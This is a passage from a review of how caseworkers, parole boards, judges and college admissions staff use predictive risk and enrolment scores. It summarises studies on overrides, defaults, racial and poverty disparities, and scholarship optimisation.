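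Parker and colleagues evaluated Rapid Safety Feedback within one state in 2022. According to Eiermann, they found that the tool did not prevent families from coming back to the agency's attention. Haim and Vaithianathan describe results that varied by county, with more investigations of poorer families in some and narrower gaps in others. Illinois announced in 2017 that it would stop using Rapid Safety Feedback. Since late 2018, more agencies have dropped scores for open investigations than have adopted them.

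### Morning and afternoon meetings

In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, teams screened reports in morning and afternoon meetings. From December 2021 the morning teams could see a score, but the afternoon teams could not because of a limit in the county's computer system. The tool was similar to Colorado's and set no default.

The researchers had about 130,000 entries, one per child per report, and planned to compare the change in the morning with the change in the afternoon. They could not make that comparison because the times recorded before the launch were unreliable, although the abstract still describes it. The remaining evidence is mostly a contrast between morning and afternoon teams after the launch.

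That comparison is fair only if the two sessions were otherwise alike. The average score was 11 in both, but morning teams handled fewer reports from medical staff and more from relatives. They also screened in 48% of reports, compared with 37% in the afternoon. From those raw figures alone, the score would seem to have increased investigations.

Haim and Vaithianathan reach the opposite conclusion for low-risk families. In their fullest model, which covers 6,845 entries and adjusts for supervisors, dates and types of report, the investigation rate for low- and medium-risk reports was roughly 9 points lower when staff used the score. The evidence for this difference is weak, and the rate for high-risk reports hardly changed. They also report that staff sent fewer low-risk families to a formal investigation and more to a milder assessment. The fall in formal investigations was about 16 points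 without adjustments, but only about one point in the fullest model.

Another test, called a regression discontinuity, compared families just on either side of the lines where the display changes colour, such as from orange to red when a score passes from high to very high. These families have almost the same risk but look different to staff. Investigations rose where orange became red, unexpectedly fell where "very low" became "low", and did not change clearly at the other two lines. With one rise and one fall among four tests, the colours may have had no real effect.

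Staff consulted the score more often over time, even as its estimated effect shrank. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that screeners may have learned from the score or learned to ignore it, or that the model may have become less accurate. Vaithianathan is also an author of this study.

### Why the studies disagree on race and poverty

The two main Allegheny studies give explanations for smaller racial disparities that seem opposed, but they can both be right because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions with decisions based on the score alone, and they credit staff who departed from the score. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff decisions with the staff's own earlier ones, and they credit a default that discouraged departing from the score.

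Suppose, for example, that the score flags 40 of every 100 Black families reported to the hotline and 25 of every 100 white families. Staff at first investigate 70% of the flagged Black families and 60% of the flagged white families, or 28 and 15 families, a gap of 13. If a default to investigate raises both rates to 80%, staff investigate 32 and 20 families, and the gap narrows to 12. If staff could never override the default, they would investigate all 40 and 25, and the gap would widen to 15. A default can therefore reduce unequal treatment of families with the same score, while full automation increases the overall difference.

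The size of the racial gap also depends on what researchers adjust for. In the 2019 data, after the fault was fixed, Cheng and Chouldechova found that screeners investigated reports about Black children 5.5 percentage points more often than reports about white children with the same score. The gap shrank to 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when they adjusted for the supervisor, the month and detailed facts about each report. Rittenhouse and colleagues used broader categories of allegation and a longer period, and still found a gap after the launch. Adjusting for allegations will hide some racial bias if that bias affects which allegations callers make, but leaving them out may make a real difference in danger look like bias.

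Whether investigation rates in Allegheny rose or fell after the launch depends on how researchers count. In Cheng and colleagues' figures, which count children and start in 2015, the rate rose by 9 points for Black children and 12 for white children. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' unadjusted figures, which count reports and start in 2010, the rate fell by 4 points for reports about Black children and barely changed for those about white children. The gap between Black and white rates narrows in both, but only Rittenhouse and colleagues' figures suggest that Black families faced fewer investigations than before.

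Allegheny's before-and-after studies did not measure the effect on poor families, so the evidence on poverty comes mostly from other places and from a later stage of the process. Rapid Safety Feedback prompts a second look at families an investigator has already visited. The families it flags have long agency records, which poor families are more likely to have. A tool of this kind could reduce differences between racial groups and still increase attention to poor families of every race. In the Colorado trial, following the score alone would also have sent investigators to more low-income families than staff chose.

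Defaults probably explain much of why the effects differ in size. Allegheny's clearest and most lasting change was among reports with scores that screeners needed a supervisor's approval to override, whereas the western county's teams could ignore the score, and its influence soon faded. But the counties also differ in other ways. Allegheny has individual screeners instead of teams, and about half of its reports involve a Black child. A much better test would be for a county to add a default to an existing score and change nothing else.

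## Records of parole, bail and sentencing decisions

Some critics of risk scores in criminal justice say that parole boards and judges largely ignore the scores, while others say that boards and judges follow them and stop considering the person. Researchers can test both claims against official records, but the records can't show what prisoners who were refused parole would have done if released. Few studies of parole have overcome this problem, so some of the evidence below comes from bail and sentencing.

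### Pennsylvania's late forecasts

Between July and December 2012, when Pennsylvania's parole board was introducing random-forest forecasts, some forecasts reached the board before the hearing and others came too late, usually because the data were not ready. The late forecasts were still available to Berk, so he could compare decisions about people with the same forecast, depending on whether board members could see it. The comparison covers 14,283 prisoners at their first hearing after serving the minimum sentence.

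Whether a forecast arrived in time seemed to depend little on the prisoner's characteristics. Across all types of hearing, prisoners with and without a forecast had similar ages, arrest records and numbers of misconduct reports. But 54% of those with a forecast were in prison for a violent crime, against 34% of those without, because staff had prioritised violent cases. Berk therefore analysed violent and non-violent offenders separately.

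The board paroled 62% of prisoners when the forecast was late and 58% when it was available. The mix of crimes may explain about half of that gap. Overall, the board paroled 62% of non-violent offenders and 52% of violent ones, so a group whose share of violent offenders was 20 percentage points higher would have a release rate about 2 points lower even if nobody read the forecasts.

The table shows the share of people the board paroled when the forecast carried the "high reliability" label. The column headings refer to the crime for which the person was in prison.

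| Forecast | Non-violent crime, forecast late | Non-violent crime, forecast available | Violent crime, forecast late | Violent crime, forecast available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest for a violent crime | 54% | 39% | 40% | 41% |
| Arrest for another crime | 51% | 52% | 47% | 45% |
| No arrest | 70% | 73% | 58% | 60% |

Parole board members paroled people with a forecast of "no arrest" most often, and the pattern was almost the same when the members did not have the forecasts. They already had the prison record, the state's parole guidelines and an older risk questionnaire, which contained much of the same information. Agreement between forecasts and decisions therefore does not by itself show that the forecasts influenced the members.

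The forecasts may have affected decisions about one group, non-violent offenders with a highly reliable forecast of violence. The share of this group paroled was 15 points lower when members could see the forecast, which indicated a risk that the conviction did not. Among violent offenders, a similar fall (from 61% to 43%) appeared only when the forecast had medium reliability. Berk does not report how many people each percentage is based on and treats the overall pattern as unchanged. Members did not treat the forecast as an order, since they released about four in ten people with the most reliable forecasts of violence.

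### Who got out, and how many were arrested

The board could change which people it releases without changing its release rate. To check for this, Berk trained a model to predict the decisions members made when they had forecasts, and applied it to 5,153 prisoners whose forecasts had been late. The model predicted the opposite decision for 17% of the prisoners who had been paroled and 48% of those who had been refused. Berk concludes that the forecasts could have changed many decisions, mainly by helping members distinguish people likely to commit non-violent crimes from people likely to commit none.

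The reversals are weak evidence of such a change, because the model's ordinary errors could have produced all of them. They imply that the model matched about 71% of the board's decisions, and Berk reports that models of this kind reproduce only about 70%. The model's projections also imply that the board would have paroled about 70% of this group if it had seen the forecasts, but it paroled only 58% of the people whose forecasts it did see. Berk warns against taking the projected figures literally.

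Berk compared 10,381 people released before and after the changeover, following each for two years. Before the changeover, about 29% were arrested for a non-violent crime while under supervision, and 3.6% for a violent one. Afterward, the odds of a non-violent arrest, compared with no arrest, were 0.81 times as high, and the odds of a violent arrest were 0.66 times as high. These figures imply that the share of people arrested fell from about 33% to 28%.

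Berk made this estimate using a regression discontinuity based on time. He assumed that arrests were following a steady trend and attributed any sudden drop at the changeover to the forecasts. Because the forecasts were introduced gradually over six months, he tried four possible changeover dates, and the results were similar. When he allowed the trend to curve, the estimates stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant. Any change in how officers supervised people at about that time would also have affected the result, though Berk knew of none.

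The fall in arrests is also large for such a small change in decisions. Suppose that out of every 100 prisoners, the board released 62 before the change and police arrested 20 of them, and that afterward it released 58 and police arrested 16. If the board only refused four more people, all four would have to be people whom police would otherwise have arrested. More plausibly, the board also released safer prisoners in place of many riskier ones, but the evidence for that, described above, is weak. Berk points out that the data on decisions come from the months when the forecasts were being introduced, and that board members may have used the forecasts more later.

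### Low-risk prisoners refused in New York

A parole board can also neglect risk when it has no new forecast to consult. *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (Laqueur and Copus, 2022) estimates how far New York's board was from releasing the people least likely to be arrested. It covers men who had hearings between 2012 and 2015, when the board granted parole in just under 20% of cases.

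Researchers used the records of 4,168 men released on parole to build a model that predicts arrest within three years. It combined several methods, including a random forest and the lasso, and used 91 facts about each man, his sentence and his arrest record. Its AUC was 0.79 for any arrest and about 0.72 for a violent felony arrest. The predicted risks for men the parole board had refused were much like those for men it had released. The researchers predicted that if the board had released everyone, 35% would have been arrested within three years, compared with 31% of those it did release.

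That comparison could be unfair to the board, because commissioners may have seen warning signs that the records leave out. Laqueur and Copus checked for this selective labels problem in three ways:

- They looked at 3,642 men who had a second hearing after a refusal. If hidden warning signs had caused the refusals, few of these men should have won parole the second time. The model had put their chance at the first hearing at 20% on average, and 24% succeeded at the second.
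- They followed 6,784 refused men who later left prison because their sentences ended. The model predicted arrests in general about correctly, but 11.7% had a violent felony arrest when it had predicted 9%.
- They used a rise in the release rate to 31% in 2017, after bad publicity and new appointments to the board. The model predicted that 15% of the men released that year would be arrested within a year, and the true figure was 17.6%. If the extra men released caused the whole error, their risk was about 50% higher than predicted.

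None of these checks is perfect. A man may change in the two years between hearings, and the second check leaves out prisoners with life sentences, who have no date on which the state must let them go. Laqueur and Copus therefore repeated their estimates on the assumption that every refused man was twice as likely to be arrested as the model predicted. The results for 2015 were:

| | Actual | Predictions correct | Refused men twice as risky as predicted |
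|---|---|---|---|
| Highest release rate without raising arrest rates | 20% | 80% | 49% |
| Any arrest, releasing the same number of men | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Violent felony arrest, releasing the same number of men | 6% | 2% | 3% |

Even under the cautious assumption, the board could have more than doubled its releases without raising the arrest rate among the people it released. Under the same assumption, 62% of the men it paroled had a higher risk of violent arrest than someone it could have released instead. Laqueur and Copus also estimate that the board could have ended the racial gap in release rates while keeping almost all of these gains.

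Even if the arrest rate stays constant, the number of arrests rises when the board releases more men. If police arrest a third of those released, releasing 20 of every 100 men leads to about seven arrests, and releasing 49 leads to about 16. Some of the additional arrests would just happen sooner, because many prisoners who are refused parole get out before long anyway. The men in the second check left prison about nine months after their last hearing.

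Commissioners may lawfully refuse parole because of the seriousness of the crime, so the results also do not show that they misjudged the risk. About 1% of the men paroled after a second-degree murder conviction were later arrested for a violent felony, compared with almost 12% of those convicted of third-degree burglary. The board released murderers slightly more often than other prisoners, but a board concerned only with risk would have released many more of them. Laqueur and Copus suspect that commissioners wanted further punishment or feared the political consequences of a mistake, but they cannot rule out poor judgement of risk. They describe their estimates as a test of both the law and the board.

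The study also cannot show whether commissioners ignored prisoners' COMPAS scores, because its data did not include them. Laqueur and Copus cite a Vera Institute review of 168 parole refusals in which most prisoners had low-risk scores. That review shows that a low score was often not enough to get parole, but it covered only refusals, so it cannot show how much a low score helped.

Boards elsewhere may give more weight to risk. Kuziemko (2012) used changes in Georgia's rules to study whether parole makes good use of costly prison space by keeping the riskiest people in prison longest. She found that the state's parole board did set prison terms this way, and that time in prison reduced the risk of reoffending.

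### Changing the level of supervision

After a prisoner is released, a parole officer decides how closely to supervise them. Meredith, Speir and Johnson (2007) report that Georgia moved this assessment from paper forms to a computer in the 2000s, with scores that changed daily as new records arrived. *Striking a Balance*, a working paper by Assamidanov and Powell (2023), examines what happened when officers overrode the recommended level of supervision, using records of people released between 2013 and 2015. Powell is an official in the department that supervises them.

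Georgia's score runs from 1 to 10. A score up to 5 means standard supervision, 6 to 8 means high, and 9 or 10 means specialised. Assamidanov and Powell looked at the 8,352 people with scores next to a boundary (5, 6, 8 or 9), because people on either side of one should be similar. Officers overrode the recommendation for 26% of them. (The paper gives 1,254 stricter and 941 more lenient overrides in one table and the reverse in another. Its averages fit the second version.)

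Within three years, police rearrested 55% of the people whose officers chose stricter supervision than recommended, compared with 62% of those whose officers followed the recommendation. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Assamidanov and Powell estimate that stricter overrides reduced rearrest by 5 to 8 percentage points. More lenient overrides made no clear difference to rearrest. If both results are right, officers knew who needed more supervision and who could manage with less.

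Officers chose whom to override, which makes the effect of an override hard to measure. Assamidanov and Powell say that the department assigned officers to people at random, which could solve this problem by letting researchers compare similar people whose officers overrode often or rarely. But the paper's main calculation compares people who had an override with people who did not, so it is reliable only if the records contain everything that influenced the officer.

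Assamidanov and Powell argue that any remaining bias makes stricter overrides look less effective than they are, because officers pick people they consider dangerous. The people officers picked had more violent convictions. But they were also older, had fewer drug and property arrests, and had served longer in prison, and such people are often less likely to be arrested again. The bias could therefore make the overrides look more effective than they are.

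*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) reached a less favourable conclusion, finding that overrides by federal supervision officers did not improve prediction. The two studies can both be right, because one measured outcomes and the other measured prediction. If an officer correctly sees that someone is dangerous, supervises him more closely and so prevents a crime, a test of prediction will count the override as a mistake, because the officer expected an arrest and none came. A study of outcomes will count it as a success, but could also credit the officer when the person was never dangerous.

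### Which judges override well

Bail decisions are a better test of overrides than parole decisions, because a court may assign cases to judges more or less at random and bail judges usually have fewer lawful aims than parole boards. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The law there lets judges consider only these two risks.

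Strict judges usually see less misconduct than lenient ones because they release fewer people. To allow for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, the researchers estimated how many of the 80 with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested. They filled in the missing outcomes of detained defendants by extending the trend from strict to lenient judges to a release rate of 100%.

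On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

These shares depend heavily on how the researchers filled in missing outcomes. If they had assumed only that the detained defendants would all have behaved well or all have behaved badly, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. Several other ways of extending the trend gave results similar to the main one. But the study covered 62 judges, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, so the successful group has only about six judges.

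The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The better judges were less likely to release a defendant when the pretrial report listed aggravating circumstances. The worse judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of risk. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, and these extra detentions did not reduce misconduct.

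When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, and the worse ones on demographic facts such as race. Years of experience made no difference, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. An agency would therefore have to measure results to find its best decision-makers rather than rely on length of service. Measuring results is hard when each person decides few cases.

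The judges' overrides also cannot all be right, because their habits differ. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 misdemeanour bail cases in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Magistrates ruled the same way as their own earlier decisions in 76% of similar cases, but agreed with each other in only about 55%. A simple rule could reproduce most of each magistrate's decisions, but the rules differed between magistrates. The researchers also read the files for a sample of the decisions that no simple rule explained, and all of them involved a recording error, charges in another county, or a detail missing from the data. Magistrates sometimes have good reasons that are missing from a model's data, even if most of their disagreements have other causes.

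### Ignoring scores and deferring to them

Judges in Virginia seemed to use risk scores less over time, which gives some support to the claim that judges ignore them. The state introduced a score in the early 2000s to help judges find low-risk people who could avoid prison. In the first version of their study, from 2019, Stevenson and Doleac found that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores received shorter ones. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in imprisonment.

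Judges departed from Virginia's recommendations in consistent ways, and Stevenson and Doleac think these departures reflect other aims. Age, marriage and employment all helped to predict a departure. Youth raises a risk score, but courts have often treated it as a reason for leniency. Race also predicted departures, with longer sentences for Black defendants, and no lawful aim explains that. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a simulation in which judges always followed the advice to keep low-risk people out of prison. The state achieved more of the reduction in imprisonment it wanted, with shorter sentences and fewer people sent to prison, but reoffending rose slightly.

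The best evidence of deference comes from bail in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in only some cases. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation itself, separate from any information in the score, increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change how much blame a judge risks. If a person released on bail commits a crime, the judge can point to the recommendation if it favored release, but may take all the blame if it didn't.

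Pennsylvania's board may have changed so little because its members received a prediction of arrest but no recommendation about what to do. Allegheny County's screeners also responded most clearly where the score set a default. If this explanation is right, an agency that wants staff to use a score could attach a recommendation to it, but staff would then also follow bad recommendations more often.

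How often officials follow a score is a poor measure of how much they defer to it, because they may have reached the same view themselves. In the trial of the Public Safety Assessment described earlier, the judge followed the recommendation in about 70% of cases but made about as many errors as without it. Prisons in Catalonia, Spain, have used a tool called RisCanvi for about 15 years. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who studies such tools, calls it the "centerpiece" of the process that leads to a request for parole, and has found it about as accurate as human experts. To tell whether staff defer to RisCanvi or independently agree with it, researchers would need to know what staff thought before they saw its rating, or what they decided in similar cases without one.

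Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and they see no sign of over-reliance. An earlier analysis they cite combined 22 studies and found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias. The review's conclusion is reasonable for the judges in these studies, though the Kentucky result is an exception, and it is less well supported for parole boards. Some Louisiana board members refused everyone with a moderate or high rating before the law required it, while Pennsylvania's board members released many people with unfavorable forecasts.

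New York and Michigan require written reasons for some decisions, and these could show why a board departs from a score. A researcher could sort the reasons into doubts about the score, facts the score leaves out, and objections to the crime itself. Only the first two concern the prisoner's risk, and later arrests could help test them. But commissioners may not always write down their real reasons, especially if the law accepts some more readily than others.

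## How colleges act on predicted enrolment

A forecast of who will enrol can help a college decide how many students to admit, whom to contact, how much scholarship money to offer and which applicants to accept. A forecast that leads to a smaller scholarship or a rejection can change where a student goes, while one used only to order beds doesn't deprive anyone of a place.

### How many offers to make

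A college with room for 1,000 new students and an expected yield of 34% should admit about 2,940. To choose that number, the admissions office needs only a forecast of how many students will enrol in total. If students decide independently, chance alone will rarely move the class size more than about 50 from the target. A change that affects all students' decisions can move it further. If the yield turns out to be 37%, about 1,090 students arrive, and if it is 31%, only about 910 do.

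*Learning Strategies in Decentralized Matching Markets under Uncertain Preferences* (2020) examined yield, the share of admitted students who enrol, at 37 American colleges from 2015 to 2017 and found statistically significant changes at 13. Colleges that admitted more students were more likely to be among the 13, perhaps because a change is easier to detect in a larger group.

A college can avoid enrolling too many students by making fewer offers than it needs at first and filling the remaining places from a waiting list. In a 2025 survey by the College Board, which runs the SAT, 72% of admissions leaders at colleges that admit fewer than 40% of applicants reported using a waiting list (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026, *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions*). Forecasts for individual students can help at this stage. But *Do Machine Learning Ensembles Beat Published Quotas?*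 (2026) points out that planners also need a forecast for each degree programme before there are any applicants to score.

Small programmes are hard to plan even with good forecasts. If a programme admits ten students who each have a 40% chance of enrolling, the college should expect four, but anything from one to seven would be unsurprising. In India's central system for allocating places at technical colleges, applicants turn down 60% or more of new offers in the later rounds. *Joint Seat Allocation 2018* (2019) warns that overbooking to make up for these refusals is harder than it seems, and considers only a cautious version.

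### Whom to contact

Admissions staff can also use forecasts to decide which admitted students to call or invite to an event. Encoura, which sells a model called Yield+, says it updates the model's scores every week as students attend events, file financial-aid forms or register for orientation. The company also says the model identifies students who will enrol if staff give them more attention.

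A student's predicted chance of enrolling does not show whether a call would change it, so claiming that a call would make a difference goes further than predicting who will enrol.

*A Model to Predict Matriculation of Concordia College Applicants* describes a model meant to help one college direct its recruitment. The model was about 80% accurate and missed 18% of the students who enrolled. One of its best predictors was whether the student had paid a deposit. Like the "no longer interested" entry in Klauth's data, this mostly records a decision the student has already made.

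### How much scholarship money to offer

To set scholarships, a college needs to know how each student's chance of enrolling changes with the award. *JANOS* (2019), which presents software for such problems, gives the example of a college that can award each admitted student between $0 and $25,000. If xᵢ is student i's award and g is a model fitted to past students' decisions, the software chooses the awards that

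maximise Σ g(SATᵢ, GPAᵢ, xᵢ), subject to Σ xᵢ ≤ budget

Here SAT is the student's test score and GPA is the average school grade. Adding up the probabilities gives the expected size of the class. The example's budget allows an average of $2,000 per admitted student.

A college that cares more about income can maximise expected net tuition instead. For one student this is p(a) × (T − a), where T is full tuition, a is the award and p(a) is the chance that the student enrols with that award. Suppose tuition is $40,000 and the college is choosing between awards of $5,000 and $15,000 for two students with the same grades. (The figures are invented.)

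| | Better-off student | Poorer student |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of enrolling with $5,000 | 20% | 10% |
| Expected net tuition | $7,000 | $3,500 |
| Chance of enrolling with $15,000 | 40% | 13% |
| Expected net tuition | $10,000 | $3,250 |
| Award the formula picks | $15,000 | $5,000 |

With 100 students like the better-off one, the larger award brings in 20 more, who pay $25,000 each, for a total of $500,000. It also gives an extra $10,000 each to the 20 who would have come anyway, which costs $200,000. The college therefore gains $300,000.

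The poorer student's family cannot afford $25,000 a year, so the extra $10,000 makes little difference to the student's decision. An award of $35,000 might raise the chance of enrolling to 60%, but the expected net tuition would then be only $3,000. The formula would still select the $5,000 award, although the $35,000 award would let most students like this one attend.

The formula directs aid to students whose decision depends on the price and who can pay most of it, whatever their need. It does not always favour richer students, since it would offer little to a rich student who is determined to come. Economists call this price discrimination, and Brookings' *Financial aid for students without financial need* explains how a college can set a high list price and then discount it to what each family is willing to pay.

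Applicants who apply through early decision commit to enrol if admitted, which reveals their willingness to pay. According to *The College Application Problem* (2022), this may improve their chance of admission but gives the college less reason to offer them discretionary aid. In the formula, their chance of enrolling is already close to 100%, so a larger award would reduce what they pay and barely change whether they enrol.

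### Who chooses the awards

Aid officers usually pick the award plan themselves, often with consultants' advice, but some newer software generates and compares thousands of plans. Staff who use it control the outcome mainly by setting its goal and limits, such as a maximum award. Brookings reports that the default goal in one vendor's software, Othot, is to spend as little on scholarships as possible while maintaining enrolment. Liaison's *Knowledge Is Power*, a vendor's description of a conference talk, says that Othot also lets staff test "what-if" changes to aid, timing and policy.

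A large American public university tried this kind of optimisation on scholarships for applicants from other states. *Artificial Intelligence and Cost Reduction in Public Higher Education* (2026) summarises a 2020 study by Aulck and colleagues, who compared seven types of model and used the best one to score possible award plans. A genetic algorithm repeatedly combined the most successful plans to make new ones. The chosen plan lowered awards overall and added a new, smaller scholarship worth 4% to 8% of tuition. Brookings reports that yield rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, though other changes at the same time could have contributed.

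The same methods can serve poorer students if a college chooses that goal. In 2022, Phan and colleagues used an algorithm to pursue several aims at once, including affordability and access. According to the 2026 review, it found seven plans that were predicted to more than double their measure of access while raising spending on aid by no more than 7%. The predictions are based on past data, so they depend on the model being right about how students would respond to awards that few had received.

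*The Subprime PLUS Loan Crisis* (Burd, 2026) identified 41 universities that seemed to be using aid to attract wealthier students while leaving poorer families to borrow. In 2023 these universities spent $2.4 billion of their own aid, nearly 40% of the total, on students without financial need. First-year students from families earning $30,000 or less still owed an average of $18,000 after grants. Many of their parents take out federal Parent PLUS loans, which could cover the whole remaining cost until July 2026 and are now capped at $65,000 per student.

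Burd picked the 41 universities because their figures looked extreme, so they do not represent colleges in general. The figures include what the universities awarded but not whether an algorithm recommended it. Marquette University, one of the 41, told Wisconsin Public Radio that it is working to reduce costs for low- and middle-income families, and that its typical low-income graduate recovers the cost through higher earnings in under two years.

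Some colleges now use enrolment forecasts to set a lower price for all students. Carroll College in Montana modelled enrolment at several prices before deciding to cut tuition by 40%, starting in autumn 2027, according to Mint's *Colleges Once Saw High Tuition as a Sign of Quality*. The college's administrators chose a price that still allows it to offer scholarships.

### Whom to admit

It is less obvious why a college should consider how likely students are to enrol when choosing whom to admit. *Test-Optional Admissions* (2023) models a college that gains u if a student enrols and nothing if the student goes elsewhere. If the student enrols with probability y, an offer is worth y × u on average. This is positive whenever u is positive, so the college should admit every student it would like to have, however unlikely they are to enrol.

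Limited space barely changes this result. A student with a 20% chance of enrolling brings a fifth of the expected benefit but also takes up, on average, a fifth of a place, so the expected benefit per place is still u. The result does change if a college gives up seeing some applicants' test scores by making them optional. Among applicants who look identical without scores, the strongest may be the least likely to enrol, and in that case the students who enrol are weaker on average than those admitted.

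A college that wants to look selective also has a reason to consider how likely applicants are to enrol. To enrol 100 students, it must admit 400 applicants with a 25% chance of coming, but only 200 with a 50% chance. Admitting the 200 gives it a lower acceptance rate and a higher yield.

Colleges often judge how likely an applicant is to enrol by "demonstrated interest", meaning contact with the college, such as a campus visit. Dearden, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Demonstrated Interest*, studied 12,501 applicants to one highly selective university over two admissions cycles, excluding early applicants. They had records of every contact between these applicants and the admissions office.

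On-site contact such as a tour raised the chance of admission by about 34 percentage points for applicants in the top quarter of SAT scores and by about 22 points for those in the next quarter, according to *Signaling Behavior in College Admissions*, Lehigh University's summary of the study. Before the study was published, Inside Higher Ed reported an increase of up to 40 points. Contacts that took more time and money, such as visiting the campus, mattered more than attending a session at the student's own school.

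Dearden and colleagues think the university was trying to improve its yield, because the strongest applicants have the most offers elsewhere. This is plausible, but weaker applicants may have had too little chance of admission for a visit to help much. Visitors may also have written better essays or had other strengths missing from the data, and the researchers found that applicants who showed interest tended to be stronger. The study is therefore good evidence that visitors had an advantage in admission to this university, but weaker evidence of how much of that advantage came from the visit.

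The advantage is hard to justify if it depends on money. The Institute for Higher Education Policy (IHEP) objects that many rural and low-income students cannot afford to travel to a campus. IHEP reports that at one selective university, 81% of the students who visited in person to attract recruiters' attention were white and lived fairly close. Dearden and colleagues suggest paying for low-income applicants' visits, which would help with the cost but not with the time away from a job or family.

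More recently, the admissions consultancy College Transitions found that 175 of about 312 selective colleges say they consider applicants' interest (*How to Demonstrate Interest in Your Prospective Colleges*). Only 39 of them call it "important" or "very important". Among private colleges, 70% consider it, compared with 35% of public ones. These figures don't show how much interest helps an applicant.

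Admissions readers or committees make the final choice at these colleges, and they may never see a calculated probability. On Bucknell University's podcast *College Admissions Insider*, a staff member says the university's system shows whether an applicant has visited campus or met a travelling recruiter. An admissions reader who sees that history can guess whether the applicant will enrol without using a model.

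### Surveys of use

The most detailed figures come from RNL, a company that sells enrolment models and advice. Its *2025 Marketing and Recruitment Practices for Undergraduate Students* (2025) surveyed 114 institutions about their practices in 2024.

| Practice | Four-year private | Four-year public | Two-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model of who will enrol | 80% | 62% | 15% |
| Aid awards set using predicted enrolment at different amounts | 73% | 46% | 20% |
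| Scores based on online behaviour | 50% | 24% | 10% |
| Staff contact admitted students and record their interest | 76% | 68% | 55% |

Nearly all the four-year colleges that used the first two practices called them effective. Those ratings are the colleges' own opinions, and RNL has a commercial interest in the results.

Other surveys give much lower figures. In the College Board's survey, 13% of colleges used AI for statistical enrolment analysis, though half were considering it. Higher Ed Dive's *New survey reveals higher ed missing crucial opportunities with AI* (2024), which promotes a survey by the vendor Liaison, reports that 39% used "predictive AI" for enrolment.

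Much of the difference probably comes from the word "AI". In RNL's survey, 80% of private four-year colleges used a statistical model of enrolment, but only 14% said they used AI in enrolment operations. Cook adds in *How AI Is Rewriting the Playbook for Enrollment Management* that many widely used enrolment platforms already contain predictive models, so staff may use one without thinking of it as AI. The samples are also small. The College Board wrote to about 2,800 institutions and received 345 replies.

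### Engler's objection and the colleges' reply

Alex Engler, who wrote the Brookings report on enrolment algorithms, argues that colleges should not use enrolment likelihood in admission or need-based aid. In admission, he thinks it can only distract from judging whether the applicant deserves a place. Need-based aid should depend on what a family can afford, whereas an enrolment formula is designed to find the smallest award that will get the student to enrol.

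Engler also objects that enrolment is the wrong goal. He cites a study in which an extra $1,000 of merit aid raised a student's odds of graduating by about 0.9%, while an extra $1,000 of unsubsidised loans cut low-income students' likelihood of graduating by more than 5%. Under a formula that predicts only enrolment, a student who enrols, borrows heavily and drops out still counts as a success. Engler accepts the use of forecasts to plan budgets, courses and housing. He would also let colleges use them to set merit scholarships if they checked the effect on graduation and did not reduce average aid.

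Colleges and their consultants reply that most institutions cannot survive without tuition. Schraeder (2022), in *Why Colleges Use Data Analytics to Inform Financial Aid Strategy*, makes this case for EAB, a large consultancy where he is a vice president. He says that the models inform a college's policy without dictating it, and that they are more likely to increase aid than to cut it. Engler expects the opposite. They could both be right if Schraeder means total aid and Engler means aid per student. For example, a college that goes from 1,000 students with an average award of $10,000 to 1,200 students with an average of $9,000 spends $800,000 more on aid but less per student.

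The colleges' best argument is that wealthier students' tuition can pay for poorer students' aid. Burd concedes this may happen at colleges committed to meeting students' full need. But the 41 universities on Burd's list met only 74% of need on average among first-year students receiving aid, so extra revenue does not guarantee enough aid for the neediest students.

Colleges also need forecasts to avoid admitting more students than they can house. This is a good reason to predict total enrolment, but the admissions office can choose applicants on merit first and then add up their probabilities of enrolling to decide how many offers to make, which Engler's rule would allow.

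Waiting lists are a harder case because a college with 20 empty places in June needs students who will accept quickly, and every refusal causes delay. Before making an offer, the college could ask students on the list whether they would still come. Asking them is fairer than using a score that may count distance from home or a missed campus visit against them.

### Why outsiders know so little

Little public evidence shows how admissions and aid staff use these scores. The trial described earlier, at a selective university, used a score that predicted admission, not enrolment. Colleges say that people make every decision, but that doesn't show whether a reader sees an applicant's predicted likelihood of enrolling before voting, or how often an aid officer changes a suggested award. In its questionnaire, the College Board asks whether a college uses AI for enrolment analysis, but not who sees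 the results.

Georgia Nugent, who led two colleges that used such consultants, gives one of the few first-hand accounts. In a news report reproduced in the House Judiciary Committee's *Republicans Demand Information From Firms That Help Set College Prices* (2025), she said that when the algorithm conflicted with the colleges' values, "we didn't just blindly take what the algorithm said." Her account shows that leaders can reject a plan, but not how often they do or whether their changes help students.

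Most colleges buy their models, which is one reason for the secrecy. The vendor keeps the formula private to protect it from competitors, while the college holds the records of what its staff did. A researcher who wants to compare suggested and final awards may therefore need both to cooperate. The college may also not want families to learn what would get them a larger discount. Engler had to piece together his description from vendors' documents, software training and interviews with developers.

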